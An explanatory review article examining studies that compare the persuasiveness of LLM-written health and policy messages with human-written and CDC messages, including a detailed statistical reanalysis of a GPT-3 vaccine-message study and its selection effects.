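# Evidence on whether AI-written messages persuade better than human-written or official ones

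## What is compared and how persuasion is measured

Large language models (LLMs) are AI systems that learn from large amounts of text and write new text in reply to an instruction. Since about 2021, researchers have compared LLM-written messages with human-written ones, and several have reported that readers find the LLM-written messages more persuasive. The best-known result is from *Working with AI to persuade* (Karinshak, Liu and colleagues, 2023), in which readers rated vaccine messages from GPT-3, a model released in 2020, above messages from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC).

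Researchers measure persuasion in several ways. Some ask readers how convincing a message seemed. Others check whether readers changed their opinion, plan to act, or later acted. A message can do better than its rival on one measure and equally well on another, so whether AI persuades better depends on the measure. It also depends on who wrote the human message and whether anyone selected from the AI's output before readers saw it.

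### How an LLM writes a persuasive message

GPT-3 and its successors write by predicting the next word. The model calculates how likely each possible word is, given the user's request (the prompt) and the text so far. It adds one of the likely words and repeats the step until the message is complete. A request for persuasion makes the model more likely to produce the sort of writing that tends to follow such requests. The procedure does not include checking the facts or testing the message on a reader.

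The prompt can be very simple. In *LLM-generated messages can persuade humans on policy issues*, Bai, Voelkel and colleagues (2025) told GPT-3 to "try your best to write a message of about 200 words" in favour of a smoking ban in public places. The model picks its words partly by chance, so the same prompt gives texts that differ in wording and quality. Karinshak and colleagues gave GPT-3 one vaccine prompt twice. The first reply urged readers to get vaccinated soon so that they could go back to travelling, working and seeing friends. The second was useless as a public health message because it told readers to take the information from the vaccine's package insert to their doctor "to help this process go smoothly".

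In an AI-only condition, readers see the AI's outputs as they come. In a human-selected condition, people first choose the best ones, a step known as curation. Bai and colleagues tested both, using 50 messages that GPT-3 wrote in support of the smoking ban. One group of readers got a message drawn at random from the 50. Another group got messages selected by 300 people, who each picked, from five of the messages, the one they thought most likely to persuade. A third group read messages written by people.

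Selecting which AI-written messages to count can change whether AI or human writing appears more persuasive. In *How persuasive is AI-generated propaganda?*, Goldstein, Chao and colleagues (2024) took six articles from covert Iranian or Russian propaganda campaigns, had GPT-3 write three articles on each of the same topics, and asked 8,221 US adults whether they agreed with each article's main claim. After reading the original propaganda, 47.4% agreed, compared with 43.5% after reading GPT-3's unsorted articles. Dropping the two of the 18 GPT-3 articles that failed to make the claim raised GPT-3's figure to 45.6%. Using better-written prompts and counting only the best of the three articles on each topic raised it to 52.7%, above the human originals. That last figure overstates how persuasive GPT-3 was, because "best" meant the article that scored highest with the study's own readers, and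 the top scorer of three equally good articles will look better than average by luck alone. The human figure got no such boost, since each topic had only one human article.

Selection can also favour the human side. *Evidence of a log scaling law for political persuasion* (2024) compared 720 messages from 24 models with ten human messages that earlier research had already found persuasive.

### Which humans

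The easiest human writers to recruit are lay people from online survey panels. Those in the smoking-ban experiment were untrained and already favoured the ban. They had to write at least 125 words and knew that the author of the most persuasive message would get $100.

Expert writers are harder for AI to out-persuade than ordinary people. The survey *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024) describes an experiment in which political messages by GPT-4, a later OpenAI model, were about as persuasive as those of professional consultants. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) shows most clearly how much the choice of human matters. It compared current models with several groups of persuaders on British policy questions. The AI's lead was 8.2 percentage points over ordinary panel members, 5.6 over the best performers from a persuasion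 tournament, 5.9 over professional canvassers and 4.6 over elite competitive debaters. These were live text conversations with a median length of 14 minutes, so the sizes of these leads do not carry over to a fixed message that somebody reads once.

Official messages, which come from public health bodies such as the CDC or the UK's National Health Service, are a different kind of benchmark because their writers are not free to use whatever persuades best. The CDC's clearance policy commits the agency to scientific information that is sound, technically accurate and timely, and sets out who must approve a document before release. The CDC's *Guidelines for Ensuring the Quality of Information Disseminated to the Public* treated any publication carrying the agency's logo as official and required it to go through review. An official writer may have to cut a persuasive sentence because a reviewer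 finds it inaccurate. The lay writers competing for $100 had no such reviewer, and an LLM's output is reviewed only if somebody reads it before release. An LLM's message can therefore persuade better than an official one without meeting the standards the official writer had to meet.

Trust in official messages also varies. Brown (2026), in *Pediatricians and Health Departments Sidestep Trump’s CDC on Vaccine Guidance*, reported that many US paediatricians say they can no longer direct families to the CDC as a trusted source, and that some are writing their own material. This matters most when readers know whose message they are reading. Researchers control what readers are told about the source with a source label, a line that states, truthfully or not, who wrote or issued the message. They may also use tailored messages, which are adapted to the reader's age, personality, stated worries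 or other characteristics.

### How researchers measure an effect

Random assignment makes the groups of readers alike on average before they read anything, so a later difference between them that is too large to be due to chance can be attributed to the messages. If readers chose their own message, people already keen on vaccination might pick the official one, and their answers afterwards would reflect their existing views more than the effect of the text.

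Comparing two messages shows which did better, but not whether either had an effect. To measure the effect of each, researchers need a control group that reads no persuasive message. In the propaganda experiment, 24.4% of people who had read no article on the topic agreed with the claims. The human articles therefore raised agreement by 23.0 points and the unsorted GPT-3 articles by 19.1. Without the control group, the results would show only that the two sets differed by 3.9 points, not whether either was persuasive.

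The comparison group often reads something unrelated, so that everyone spends similar time and attention on the survey. Bai and colleagues used texts on subjects such as the history of skiing, while Hackenburg and colleagues had their comparison group chat with an AI about a neutral topic. Many researchers also ask for people's views before and after the message, to account for differences in their starting views. A message's actual effectiveness is the change in opinion, intention or behaviour measured against a comparison group.

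Studies use scales of different lengths, so researchers convert their results to a common unit, the standardised effect size. It is the difference between two group averages divided by the spread of individual scores:

$$d = \frac{M_1 - M_2}{s}, \qquad s = \sqrt{\frac{(n_1-1)s_1^2 + (n_2-1)s_2^2}{n_1+n_2-2}}$$

Here $M_1$ and $M_2$ are the group averages, $n_1$ and $n_2$ are the numbers of people in each group, and $s_1$ and $s_2$ are the standard deviations, which measure how far individuals typically are from their group's average.

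In an invented trial, 200 parents read an AI-written message and 200 read an official one. All then rate, from 0 to 100, how likely they are to have their child vaccinated within a year. The AI group averages 62 and the official group 58, with a standard deviation of 20 in each, so $d = (62 - 58)/20 = 0.2$. If the answers follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen parent from the AI group gives a higher answer than one from the official group about 56% of the time, where 50% would mean no difference. Adding a third group of parents, who read about skiing, would show the effect of each message without changing the 0.2 gap between them. If the third group averages 58, the official message had no effect. If it averages 50, the official message had an effect of 0.4 and the AI message one of 0.6.

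By a common convention, a $d$ of 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large. These labels describe the size of an effect, not its importance. The value of $d$ also depends on who takes part. Among parents who largely agree, with a standard deviation of 10, the same four-point gap would give a $d$ of 0.4. In this example, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0 to 0.4. Such an interval is built to contain the true value in 95 out of 100 repetitions of a study, and researchers call a difference statistically significant when this interval excludes zero. Some report Hedges' $g$, which is $d$ corrected for small samples; with 400 people the correction is about 0.2%. For yes-or-no outcomes such as vaccination, the difference in percentage points is usually easier to understand.

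### Four outcomes

Perceived effectiveness is readers' own rating of how convincing a message is. Karinshak and colleagues asked people how far they agreed, on a five-point scale, with statements such as "This message made me stop and think". Some questionnaires ask instead about likely results. In a trial of anti-vaping adverts, *Examining the Longitudinal Relationship between Perceived and Actual Message Effectiveness* separates "message perceptions", which concern how people process the advert, from "effects perceptions", which concern its potential to influence behaviour. Only people who have seen a message can rate it, so neither kind of rating can be compared with one from a group that saw no message. A higher rating means that readers think better of one text than of another, but does not necessarily mean that they changed their minds. For example, somebody vaccinated long ago can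 find a vaccine message excellent and have nothing left to change. Bai and colleagues note that in their field, too, liking a message and being persuaded by it often go together, but increasing the first need not increase the second.

Opinion, which psychologists usually call attitude, is a person's evaluation of a policy, a thing or an act. One of the smoking-ban questions was "Do you support or oppose a total smoking ban in all public spaces?", with answers from 0 to 100. The researchers averaged five such items and excluded people who already scored above 95, who had almost no room to move. A person can come to favour a smoking ban without planning to do anything, but opinions about one's own conduct, such as whether getting a vaccine would be good or bad for oneself, are more closely related to action. *Attitudes, Intentions and Behavior Change* (Conner and Norman, 2025) reports a pooled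 analysis of 87 interventions that had changed attitudes in randomised experiments. On average, attitudes changed by 0.47, intentions by 0.48 and behaviour by 0.38. Because the analysis included only interventions that had changed attitudes, it provides little evidence about messages that have only a slight effect on opinion.

Intention is how likely people say they are to do something. The invented trial used a typical question: "How likely are you to have your child vaccinated within the next year?" Such questions work better when they name a specific behaviour, as in "I intend to exercise five times a week", rather than a goal, as in "I intend to get fit". Changing people's intentions also changes their behaviour, but by less. Webb and Sheeran pooled 47 randomised experiments in *Does changing behavioral intentions engender behavior change?* (2006) and found that a change of 0.66 in intention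 led to a change of 0.36 in behaviour. Conner and Norman report that less of the change carried over in 11 experiments on physical activity, where a change of 0.45 in intention led to a change of 0.15 in behaviour. A study of pandemic flu vaccination in Hong Kong, *Factors Affecting Intention to Receive and Self-Reported Receipt of 2009 Pandemic (H1N1)*, cites an earlier estimate that about 47% of people who intend to act fail to do so.

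Researchers can measure behaviour by asking people what they did ("Have you had the vaccine since you read this message?") or, better, by checking records. A message's uptake is the share of people who do what it recommends. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) used a strict measure of behaviour. After a conversation with an AI, people said whether they wanted to sign a real petition, but they counted as signers only if they then went to a separate website, entered their name and email address and pressed the button.

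The AI conversations in those experiments changed both opinions and behaviour, but the versions that changed opinions most were not the ones that produced the most signatures. The correlation between the two effects was 0.05 across 15 versions, which are too few to rule out a moderate correlation. But a second experiment, with eight strategies, found a similar pattern. Supplying facts about the issue was among the best ways to change opinions but the worst way to gain signatures, adding 16.2 percentage points compared with 23.7 for the best strategy. One reason may be that opinions changed mainly among people who had not supported the cause, while the signatures came mainly from people who already had. Signing a petition also takes little effort, and Hackenburg and colleagues leave open whether their results extend to more consequential acts such as vaccination.

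Any of these outcomes can fade. When the researchers who had tested debaters and canvassers surveyed their participants again five to ten months later, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 percentage points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to 0.4. Most studies of single messages measure outcomes right after participants read the message.

It can be unclear which outcomes a pooled result is based on. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) combined 12 comparisons of LLMs with people. Eight measured opinions, two used ratings of vaccine messages, which the analysis classed as measures of attitude, and one measured intention. One measured behaviour, by recording how often people taking a quiz went along with the persuader.

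## GPT-3 vaccine messages rated against CDC messages

Karinshak and colleagues chose the CDC as their benchmark because it is a prominent and widely trusted source of health information. They expected the CDC's messages to do better because GPT-3 was trained on internet text from 2016 to 2019, which predated COVID-19, while the CDC had professional writers and experts on the disease. They registered this prediction in advance, which makes it harder to attribute the opposite result to wishful analysis.

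In Study 1, the researchers counted how often GPT-3 produced a vaccine message that a health agency could use. In Study 2, readers rated either one of ten good GPT-3 messages or one of ten CDC messages, without being told who had written it. Study 3 repeated the comparison with new readers and added source labels. Labeling a message as AI-written lowered its ratings.

### How often GPT-3 wrote a usable message

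The researchers prompted GPT-3 in plain English, as a health communicator without technical training might. They began with instructions or sentence openings such as "You should get a COVID-19 vaccine because:", sometimes adding a line of background. They ran ten such prompts three times each, which produced 30 texts. Next, they gave the model two sample messages and asked for more like them. They ran this prompt 27 times and got 52 messages, since one run could produce several. Finally, they tried davinci-instruct-beta, a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI had developed to follow instructions better, and asked it ten times for a persuasive paragraph.

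They then checked each text for accuracy, relevance and persuasion. A text was accurate if its facts were right enough to publish without edits, or if it made no factual claims. It was relevant if it was about COVID-19 vaccination and not some other illness. It counted as an attempt at persuasion if it was clear to a reasonable reader that the text was promoting a healthy behaviour.

| Prompt | Messages | Accurate | Relevant | Usable without edits |
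|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction only | 30 | 73.3% | 40.0% | 4 (13.3%) |
| Instruction with two sample messages | 52 | 57.7% | 88.5% | 16 (30.8%) |
| Instruction-following version | 10 | 40.0% | 80.0% | 2 (20.0%) |

Without samples to imitate, GPT-3 often went off topic. One message warned about rubella and another was about someone's flu shot. Samples kept it on COVID-19 vaccines, but it then made more factual claims and got more of them wrong. The 30.8% usable rate counts 13 messages that hit the length limit as failures. Excluding them, 16 of 39 messages (41%) were usable. The 20.0% for the instruction-following version is two of ten messages, too few to rank it against the others.

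A good example from the second method opens with the illness, disability or death that COVID-19 can cause and continues, "To protect your loved ones, get the vaccine." The same method also produced a text about a vaccine that did not exist, which begins "The new CAIV-19 vaccine is a nasal spray". According to the text, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had approved the spray to prevent COVID-19, and it contained weakened live viruses that could not cause illness. GPT-3 probably took the description from a nasal flu vaccine. The text is fluent and reads like a package leaflet, so a reader with no medical training would have little reason to doubt it.

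Correcting the facts in a message meant changing about four words on average. Making an unpersuasive message persuasive meant changing more than five, usually by adding a sentence. Of the 92 texts, 22 (about 24%) were usable without changes. The paper gives no measure of whether a second person checking the same texts would have agreed.

### What readers saw and what they were asked

For Study 2, the researchers picked ten of the GPT-3 messages that had passed all three checks to represent the model's best output. They took ten CDC messages from the agency's official toolkit for communicating about COVID-19 vaccination and from its recent social media posts. The CDC messages averaged 65 words and the GPT-3 messages 49.

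The readers came from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay, and each earned 75 cents. After the team dropped 21 people who finished in under a minute, 852 remained, about a third of them unvaccinated. By then COVID-19 vaccines were widely available in the United States, so most of the unvaccinated readers could have gotten a vaccine if they had wanted one.

Each person read one message, chosen at random, and then answered questions on three scales:

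- Perceived effectiveness had four items on whether the message was convincing, believable and thought-provoking, with answers from 1 ("strongly disagree") to 5 ("strongly agree").
- Argument strength had nine items, also scored from 1 to 5. One asked whether the message gave a reason for vaccination that mattered to the reader personally.
- Attitude had four items on vaccination itself. Readers placed it on a nine-point line between opposites such as "beneficial" and "harmful". The published averages include a negative one, so the line evidently ran from −4 to +4.

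The first two scales are ratings of the text. The third measures an opinion about vaccination, so it comes closer to persuasion.

Karinshak and colleagues report that GPT-3's messages scored higher than the CDC's on perceived effectiveness ($F = 4.43$), argument strength ($F = 9.03$) and attitude ($F = 17.77$). The $F$ statistic compares the gap between group averages with the gap that chance differences between readers would tend to produce. All three results are statistically significant at the usual 5% level, which requires an $F$ above roughly 3.85 for two groups of about 400. But $F$ grows with the number of readers as well as with the gap, so it does not show how much better the GPT-3 messages did.

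### How large the difference was

For Study 2, the paper lists separate averages for vaccinated and unvaccinated readers, but no overall average for each set of messages. The last two columns below are calculated from those averages, with every reader counted equally. The table covers the 808 readers for whom the paper gives a breakdown.

| | Vaccinated, CDC | Vaccinated, GPT-3 | Unvaccinated, CDC | Unvaccinated, GPT-3 | All, CDC (calculated) | All, GPT-3 (calculated) |
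|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Readers | 284 | 266 | 123 | 135 | 407 | 401 |
| Perceived effectiveness | 3.73 | 3.77 | 2.73 | 2.98 | 3.43 | 3.50 |
| Argument strength | 4.07 | 4.17 | 2.76 | 3.05 | 3.67 | 3.79 |
| Attitude | 3.46 | 3.61 | −0.39 | 0.50 | 2.30 | 2.56 |

The GPT-3 messages led by about 0.08 points on a five-point scale of perceived effectiveness. In standard deviations, the three leads were 0.08, 0.12 and 0.12. With a lead of about 0.1, a randomly chosen reader of a GPT-3 message would give a higher rating than a randomly chosen reader of a CDC message about 53% of the time. The team had planned the sample to detect an effect of 0.2, which it estimated would require at least 788 people.

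Most of GPT-3's lead over the CDC comes from unvaccinated readers. Vaccinated readers rated the two sets of messages almost the same on perceived effectiveness, at 3.73 for the CDC and 3.77 for GPT-3, while unvaccinated readers rated them 2.73 and 2.98. On the attitude scale, vaccinated readers had little room to differ because they averaged about 3.5 out of a possible 4 whichever message they had read. Unvaccinated readers averaged slightly below zero after a CDC message and slightly above it after a GPT-3 message. This gap of 0.89 points, about 0.35 standard deviations among the unvaccinated, is the largest difference in the study. Attitude is also the only scale on which the researchers found that GPT-3's lead differed significantly between the two groups. On the other two scales, chance could explain why the lead looks bigger among the unvaccinated.

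These averages are hard to square with the published $F$ values, which are too large for gaps of 0.1 standard deviations in a sample of this size. They fit if vaccinated and unvaccinated readers count equally as groups. For perceived effectiveness of the CDC messages, the two ways of averaging are:

$$\text{each reader equal: } \frac{284 \times 3.73 + 123 \times 2.73}{407} = 3.43 \qquad \text{each group equal: } \frac{3.73 + 2.73}{2} = 3.23$$

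The same sums for GPT-3 give 3.50 and 3.38. Counting the groups equally nearly doubles GPT-3's lead, from 0.08 to 0.145 points. The lead grows because GPT-3 did better among the unvaccinated, who were 32% of the readers but count for half of this average.

The table below shows the published $F$ values beside three calculations from the group averages.

| | Perceived effectiveness | Argument strength | Attitude |
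|---|---|---|---|
| Published | 4.43 | 9.03 | 17.77 |
| Each vaccination group counts equally | 4.4 | 9.1 | 17.1 |
| Each reader counts equally, vaccination ignored | 1.2 | 2.7 | 2.6 |
| Each reader counts equally, vaccination held constant | 2.7 | 7.1 | 10.9 |

Karinshak and colleagues describe their test as a one-way analysis of variance, which compares the two sets of readers and ignores everything else about them. Such a test should give values like those in the third row, none of which is significant. The published figures closely match those in the second row, which suggests that they came from a model that also included vaccination status. The degrees of freedom, which depend on the number of readers and groups in an analysis, also suggest this. They are identical to those in the paper's separate analysis of vaccination status, whereas a one-way test on the same readers would have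 had two more.

Adjusting for vaccination status is sensible in itself because it removes a large source of differences between readers that is unrelated to the messages. It also corrects a small imbalance, since 34% of the GPT-3 readers were unvaccinated against 30% of the CDC readers, and unvaccinated people gave lower ratings to everything. The last row makes this adjustment while keeping vaccinated and unvaccinated readers in the proportions in which they took part. GPT-3's lead is then 0.11 points on perceived effectiveness, 0.16 on argument strength and 0.39 on attitude. Only the last two remain significant.

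Study 2 gives fairly good evidence of a small advantage in argument strength and attitude. The evidence for an advantage in perceived effectiveness depends on treating the audience as half unvaccinated. For a campaign aimed only at unvaccinated people, the relevant estimate of that advantage is the one for that group alone, which is 0.25 points (95% confidence interval about −0.02 to 0.52).

### The repeat with new readers

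Study 3 included two groups, totaling about 440 people, who saw no source label. They read the same 20 messages with slight changes, such as the removal of links to CDC pages. GPT-3's messages again scored higher than the CDC's on perceived effectiveness (3.61 against 3.42), argument strength (3.93 against 3.60) and attitude (2.80 against 2.29).

This is better evidence about ratings than Study 2. The researchers compared the two groups directly with $t$-tests, in which each reader counts once, and all three differences were significant. The leads are also larger, at about 0.2 standard deviations for perceived effectiveness, 0.33 for argument strength and 0.23 for attitude (again calculated from the published averages). The paper does not give the share of vaccinated readers in each group, so a chance imbalance in vaccination could explain some of the increase.

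What the repeat cannot show is whether other messages would have given the same result. New readers rated the same ten texts from each side, and a few unusually good or bad ones could produce the gap both times. The published tests allow for chance in which readers took part but not for chance in which messages the researchers picked. Allowing for both makes the standard error of the gap

$$SE = \sqrt{SE_{\text{readers}}^2 + \frac{2\sigma_m^2}{10}},$$

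where $\sigma_m$ is how much the true average ratings of individual messages vary within each side. The paper reports no ratings message by message, so $\sigma_m$ is unknown. Suppose it were 0.2 points. For perceived effectiveness in the repeat, the margin of error would grow from about 0.18 to 0.25 points, and the lead of 0.19 would no longer be significant. The lead of 0.33 on argument strength would survive. Recruiting more readers would shrink only the first term under the root, and the second falls only with more messages.

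### Why readers may have preferred the GPT-3 messages

To look for an explanation in the wording, Karinshak and colleagues ran the 20 messages through Linguistic Inquiry and Word Count, a program that calculates what share of a text's words falls into categories such as risk or achievement. Three of the 14 measures differed significantly between the GPT-3 and CDC messages. Words about risk made up 5.8% of the GPT-3 messages and 1.9% of the CDC messages. Words about drives (needs and motives) made up 14.9% of the GPT-3 messages and 8.2% of the CDC messages.

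The third difference was in the share of words that appear in the program's dictionary. According to the paper's text, the CDC messages used significantly more dictionary words, but the table gives 69.5% for the CDC and 81.3% for GPT-3, and the sign of the test statistic agrees with the table. The text is probably wrong, since the CDC posts contain terms such as "mRNA" and "B.1.617.2", which a dictionary of everyday English is likely to lack.

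The researchers suggest that GPT-3's messages did well because they were more colloquial, authentic and positive, which they attribute to the model's training on online writing. The evidence for this is thin, since the differences in authenticity and tone could easily have arisen by chance with only ten messages from each source. The researchers partly acknowledge this when they warn about the small sample.

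A simpler difference is that more of the GPT-3 messages urge people to get vaccinated. The paper prints the messages in full, and six of the ten from GPT-3 tell readers to get vaccinated or say that doing so is the best or most important thing they can do, compared with two of the ten from the CDC. One CDC post explains that a fever after vaccination is normal, another describes how mRNA vaccines work, and a third advises people on how to listen to friends and relatives who have doubts. These posts may have been useful, but someone asked whether they contain a strong argument for getting vaccinated could fairly answer no.

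Some of the GPT-3 messages are also less cautious than the CDC's. One says that after vaccination a person's antibodies "will go to work right away, so that you don't get sick". The closest CDC statement is that vaccination "helps keep you from getting COVID-19". Vaccinated people did sometimes get sick, and another of the ten GPT-3 messages says that no vaccine can guarantee complete protection. Readers may well rate an unqualified promise as a stronger argument than more careful wording.

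### Selected AI output against ordinary CDC posts

These differences stem partly from how the researchers chose the messages. GPT-3's texts had to be accurate, relevant and persuasive to qualify, and the researchers used ten of the 22 that did. Texts that failed on persuasion tended to give health information without a call to action. Several CDC posts did the same, but the researchers did not screen them, reasoning that official posts are already of consistent, professional quality. That is a fair point about accuracy and style, but it does not address whether each post was meant to persuade. The researchers also say both sets aim to get people vaccinated, which is true of the CDC's campaign as a whole but hardly true of its post about fever.

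Official writing also influenced the GPT-3 messages somewhat. The researchers drew on federal and state government messages for the kind of example they put into prompts, and at least two of the ten GPT-3 texts came from the prompt with two sample messages. The message about protecting loved ones was also edited slightly. It originally ended by sending readers to the CDC's website, but the version in the list of test messages lacks that sentence.

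The study is evidence that people who sifted about 90 GPT-3 drafts could find ten that readers rated somewhat above a range of ordinary CDC posts. Comparing selected drafts is the practical test for a health agency, which would never publish GPT-3's output unread. To find out whether GPT-3 wrote better than the CDC, the team would have needed to treat both sides alike, for instance by having the same judges pick the ten most persuasive messages from a large pool of each. A third group reading unselected GPT-3 texts, as in the smoking-ban experiment by Bai and colleagues, would have shown how much of the lead came from selection.

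Others citing the work can easily omit that the messages were selected. The review *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* (2024) reports that GPT-3-written messages were "rated as significantly more persuasive" than the CDC's and produced more positive stances towards taking the vaccine, but that sentence does not mention how the messages were chosen. Karinshak and colleagues were more careful in their abstract, which calls the messages "curated".

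Unvaccinated readers' attitude scores averaged −0.39 after a CDC message and 0.50 after a GPT-3 message, but neither Study 2 nor Study 3 had a control group to show which messages changed opinions of the vaccine. If similar people who had read nothing would have averaged −0.39, the GPT-3 messages improved opinions and the CDC messages had no effect. If they would have averaged 0.50, the GPT-3 messages had no effect and the CDC messages worsened opinions, in which case an agency's best course might be to stop sending the posts.

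Karinshak and colleagues also did not ask readers whether they now intended to get vaccinated, or check later whether they had. Hölbling and colleagues, who had only the ratings to use in their pooled analysis, caution that these can overstate persuasion, because people may give a socially desirable answer or may be judging a hypothetical situation. Karinshak and colleagues caution that their readers had probably seen many vaccine messages by the time of the study, so a high rating may partly mean that a text matched what readers expected such a message to look like.

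### Supervised use of a 2020 model

Karinshak and colleagues conclude that models like GPT-3 can be useful for writing public health messages "only under systematic human review", and they regard an automated approach as unlikely to succeed. They propose that the model quickly produce many drafts and that health communicators correct the facts, remove off-topic material and add the right call to action. Finding a prompt that works takes time, but staff can reuse it in later campaigns.

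The researchers' own figures support this caution. With the best of the three methods, more than two-thirds of the messages needed changes, and only someone who knew the subject could be relied on to notice that the nasal vaccine was invented. However, the studies did not test having people edit GPT-3's drafts. Readers saw the drafts largely unedited, and the researchers list the effect of human editing as a question for later work.

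Much more capable models have since replaced GPT-3. It failed as often as it did in Study 1 partly because it is an old model and partly because its training data did not cover the subject, so its failure rate can't be used to estimate how often a current model would make such mistakes. The ratings are also dated, because they compare one early model with a set of CDC posts from around the summer of 2021. Better models do not necessarily have a bigger lead over official material. In the trial described in Penn Engineering's *Testing AI Against Public Health’s Existing Tools*, chatbots raised sceptical parents' intention to vaccinate their children against HPV, a virus that can cause cancer, by essentially the same amount as standard materials from government health agencies.

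## Other studies in which readers rated AI-written health messages

Researchers have also compared AI-written and human-written health messages using other models, topics and writers. Readers often rated the AI's messages higher, as they did with GPT-3's vaccine messages. But they rated messages by road-safety experts and a weight-loss coach above the AI's, and in one study of vaccine messages they had no clear preference.

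### Folic acid tweets and road-safety billboards

The method goes back to Schmälzle and Wilcox (2022), in *Harnessing Artificial Intelligence for Health Message Generation*. They wanted a steady supply of tweets about folic acid, a vitamin that helps prevent serious birth defects. They further trained GPT-2, the predecessor of GPT-3, on 11,311 real tweets about the vitamin so that it would write new ones in the same style.

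The model produced 1,000 tweets, from which the researchers drew 60 at random. An editor kept 30, rejecting tweets that copied a real one, contained false information or gave bad advice. The researchers also drew 30 real tweets at random from more than 10,000 and used them as they were. Without knowing where each tweet came from, 129 students rated the 30 AI tweets and the 30 real ones for clarity and quality on five-point scales. Quality meant how suitable a tweet was for increasing public knowledge of folic acid. The AI tweets averaged 3.58 for clarity and 3.57 for quality, compared with 3.34 and 3.30 for the real ones. The difference was statistically significant for quality and borderline for clarity.

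Schmälzle and Wilcox warn that this result does not show that AI-written tweets are better, because they compared selected AI tweets with a random sample of real ones. The AI tweets' quality scores varied less from tweet to tweet (standard deviation 0.32, against 0.53 for the real tweets), as one might expect after an editor had removed the worst.

*Comparing AI and human-generated health messages in an Arabic cultural context* (Hussain, Schmälzle and colleagues, 2025) used much the same two questions for road-safety billboards in the United Arab Emirates. Three of the researchers wrote 15 messages each, and the team chose 15 of the 45. GPT-4 wrote only 15, which the team used after checking that they were appropriate. The 186 readers, mostly young adults, found the human messages clearer (4.08 against 3.89). They also rated them slightly higher for quality (4.12 against 4.04), but that difference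 could easily be due to chance. In both studies, the side with more drafts to choose from did better. Selection may not fully explain this, since the topic, the model and the skill of the human writers also differed. Hussain and colleagues think the human messages gained from local references and more natural phrasing.

### Two more studies of vaccine messages

Xia, Song and Zhu (2025), in *A comparison of the persuasiveness of human and ChatGPT generated pro-vaccine messages*, compared human and GPT-4 messages about HPV vaccination. The messages covered 17 themes that young Chinese women consider when deciding about the vaccine. Sixty students rated how persuasive each message was, on a single seven-point question. GPT-4's messages scored significantly higher on side effects, stigma and two themes about what other people do. The human message scored higher on convenience.

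Xia and colleagues ran a separate test for each theme and mention no correction for running so many. At the usual 5% level, a test has a 1 in 20 chance of coming out significant when there is no real difference. With 17 independent tests, the chance of at least one such false alarm is $1 - 0.95^{17}$, or 58%, and the expected number is below one. Five significant themes are more than luck would usually produce, so some of the differences are probably real, but the results do not show which. Using a threshold of 0.05/17, or about 0.003, for each test would have kept the overall risk of a false alarm to 5%.

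Differences that reach significance in a sample of 60 also tend to be larger than the true ones. Here a gap is significant only if it reaches about 0.26 standard deviations of the differences between each reader's two ratings. If the true gap on a theme were 0.15, the researchers would usually miss it, and if they did find it in GPT-4's favour, they would report at least 0.26. There may therefore be real differences on some of the 12 themes without a significant one, and the true gaps on the other five are probably smaller than reported.

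In *Working with Large Language Models to Enhance Messaging Effectiveness for Vaccine Confidence*, Gullison and Fu (2025) asked ChatGPT to make six existing messages "more interesting". The messages came from sources including the CDC, the World Health Organization and a local health department. For each message, 138 readers chose whether the original or the revision was more convincing, and said by how much. On a scale from −5 (strongly favouring the original) to 5 (strongly favouring ChatGPT's revision), the average was 0.11, which is not significantly different from zero.

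Even that small lead may come from the order of the messages. ChatGPT's version averaged 0.79 in the four pairs where it came first and −1.21 in the two where it came second. Weighting the two positions equally turns the overall result into a slight preference for the originals, of about 0.2 points. But ChatGPT's version came second in only two pairs, too few to tell whether readers disliked those particular revisions or tended to pick whatever they read first.

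### Fact-checkers and health professionals

*Communication Styles and Reader Preferences of LLM and Human Experts* (Zhou, Venkatachalam and colleagues, 2025) reports the result most favourable to AI among the studies that compared AI messages with professionally written ones of matched length. The researchers collected articles in which professional fact-checkers corrected false claims about COVID-19, and had GPT-4 and two open models, Llama 2 and Mistral, write articles on the same claims. Ninety-nine US adults each compared five pairs on a seven-point scale, giving 495 responses. Readers found the LLM article more persuasive in 61.8% of responses and the human one in 29.1%. Responses from the same person are not independent, but a split this wide would be significant even with one response per reader.

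Software designed to detect persuasive strategies gave the opposite result, scoring the LLM articles lower on use of evidence, credibility and impact of language. But when Zhou and colleagues tested about 26 characteristics of the readers and articles, none of these three scores was significantly related to readers' choices. The only significant result was that readers tended to prefer LLM articles that referred less to authority than the human ones did, and chance alone would produce about one significant result in 26. The software's developers had also built it to analyse written requests, which are quite different from fact-checks.

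GPT-4 also did well in *The Last JITAI?* (2024), which compared short messages encouraging physical activity in an imagined heart rehabilitation programme. The raters, 58 health professionals and lay people, judged GPT-4's messages more effective, engaging and professional than those written by either group. Its estimated lead over both groups in effectiveness was about 1.2. The review *Large language models for promoting physical activity* (2026) points out that the study had no real patients and did not measure whether anyone exercised more.

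### Length, clarity and structure

Greater length, a tidier structure or a kinder tone could each raise a text's ratings without making it more persuasive.

Length may partly explain why people rate AI replies to patients more highly. In *Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence–Generated Responses to Patient Messages* (2024), AI replies averaged 1,471 characters and clinicians' replies 254. Satisfaction averaged 3.96 with the AI replies and 3.05 with the clinicians'. Satisfaction was higher with longer clinician replies but did not detectably vary with the length of AI replies. Perhaps very short replies disappoint people, and extra length stops helping once a reply is long enough. Readers in *User evaluation of AI- and human-generated responses in digital health communication* (Schulz, Adämmer and colleagues, 2026) preferred ChatGPT's answer to a physiotherapist's, but ChatGPT's was much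 longer and more structured, so the researchers could not separate the effects of length and structure from those of the rest of the writing.

Zhou and colleagues controlled for length by showing readers only human articles of 250 to 350 words. The LLM articles still did better, so length cannot explain that result. However, the fact-checkers' articles averaged 765 words, and the short ones may not have been their best work. Gullison and Fu asked for revisions only five words longer than the originals. Xia and colleagues told GPT-4 to stay within 100 words, but limiting only the AI's messages does not ensure that the human ones were the same length. The folic acid tweets and the billboards were short whether a person or an AI wrote them. GPT-3's vaccine messages were shorter on average than the CDC's, so greater length does not explain their lead either.

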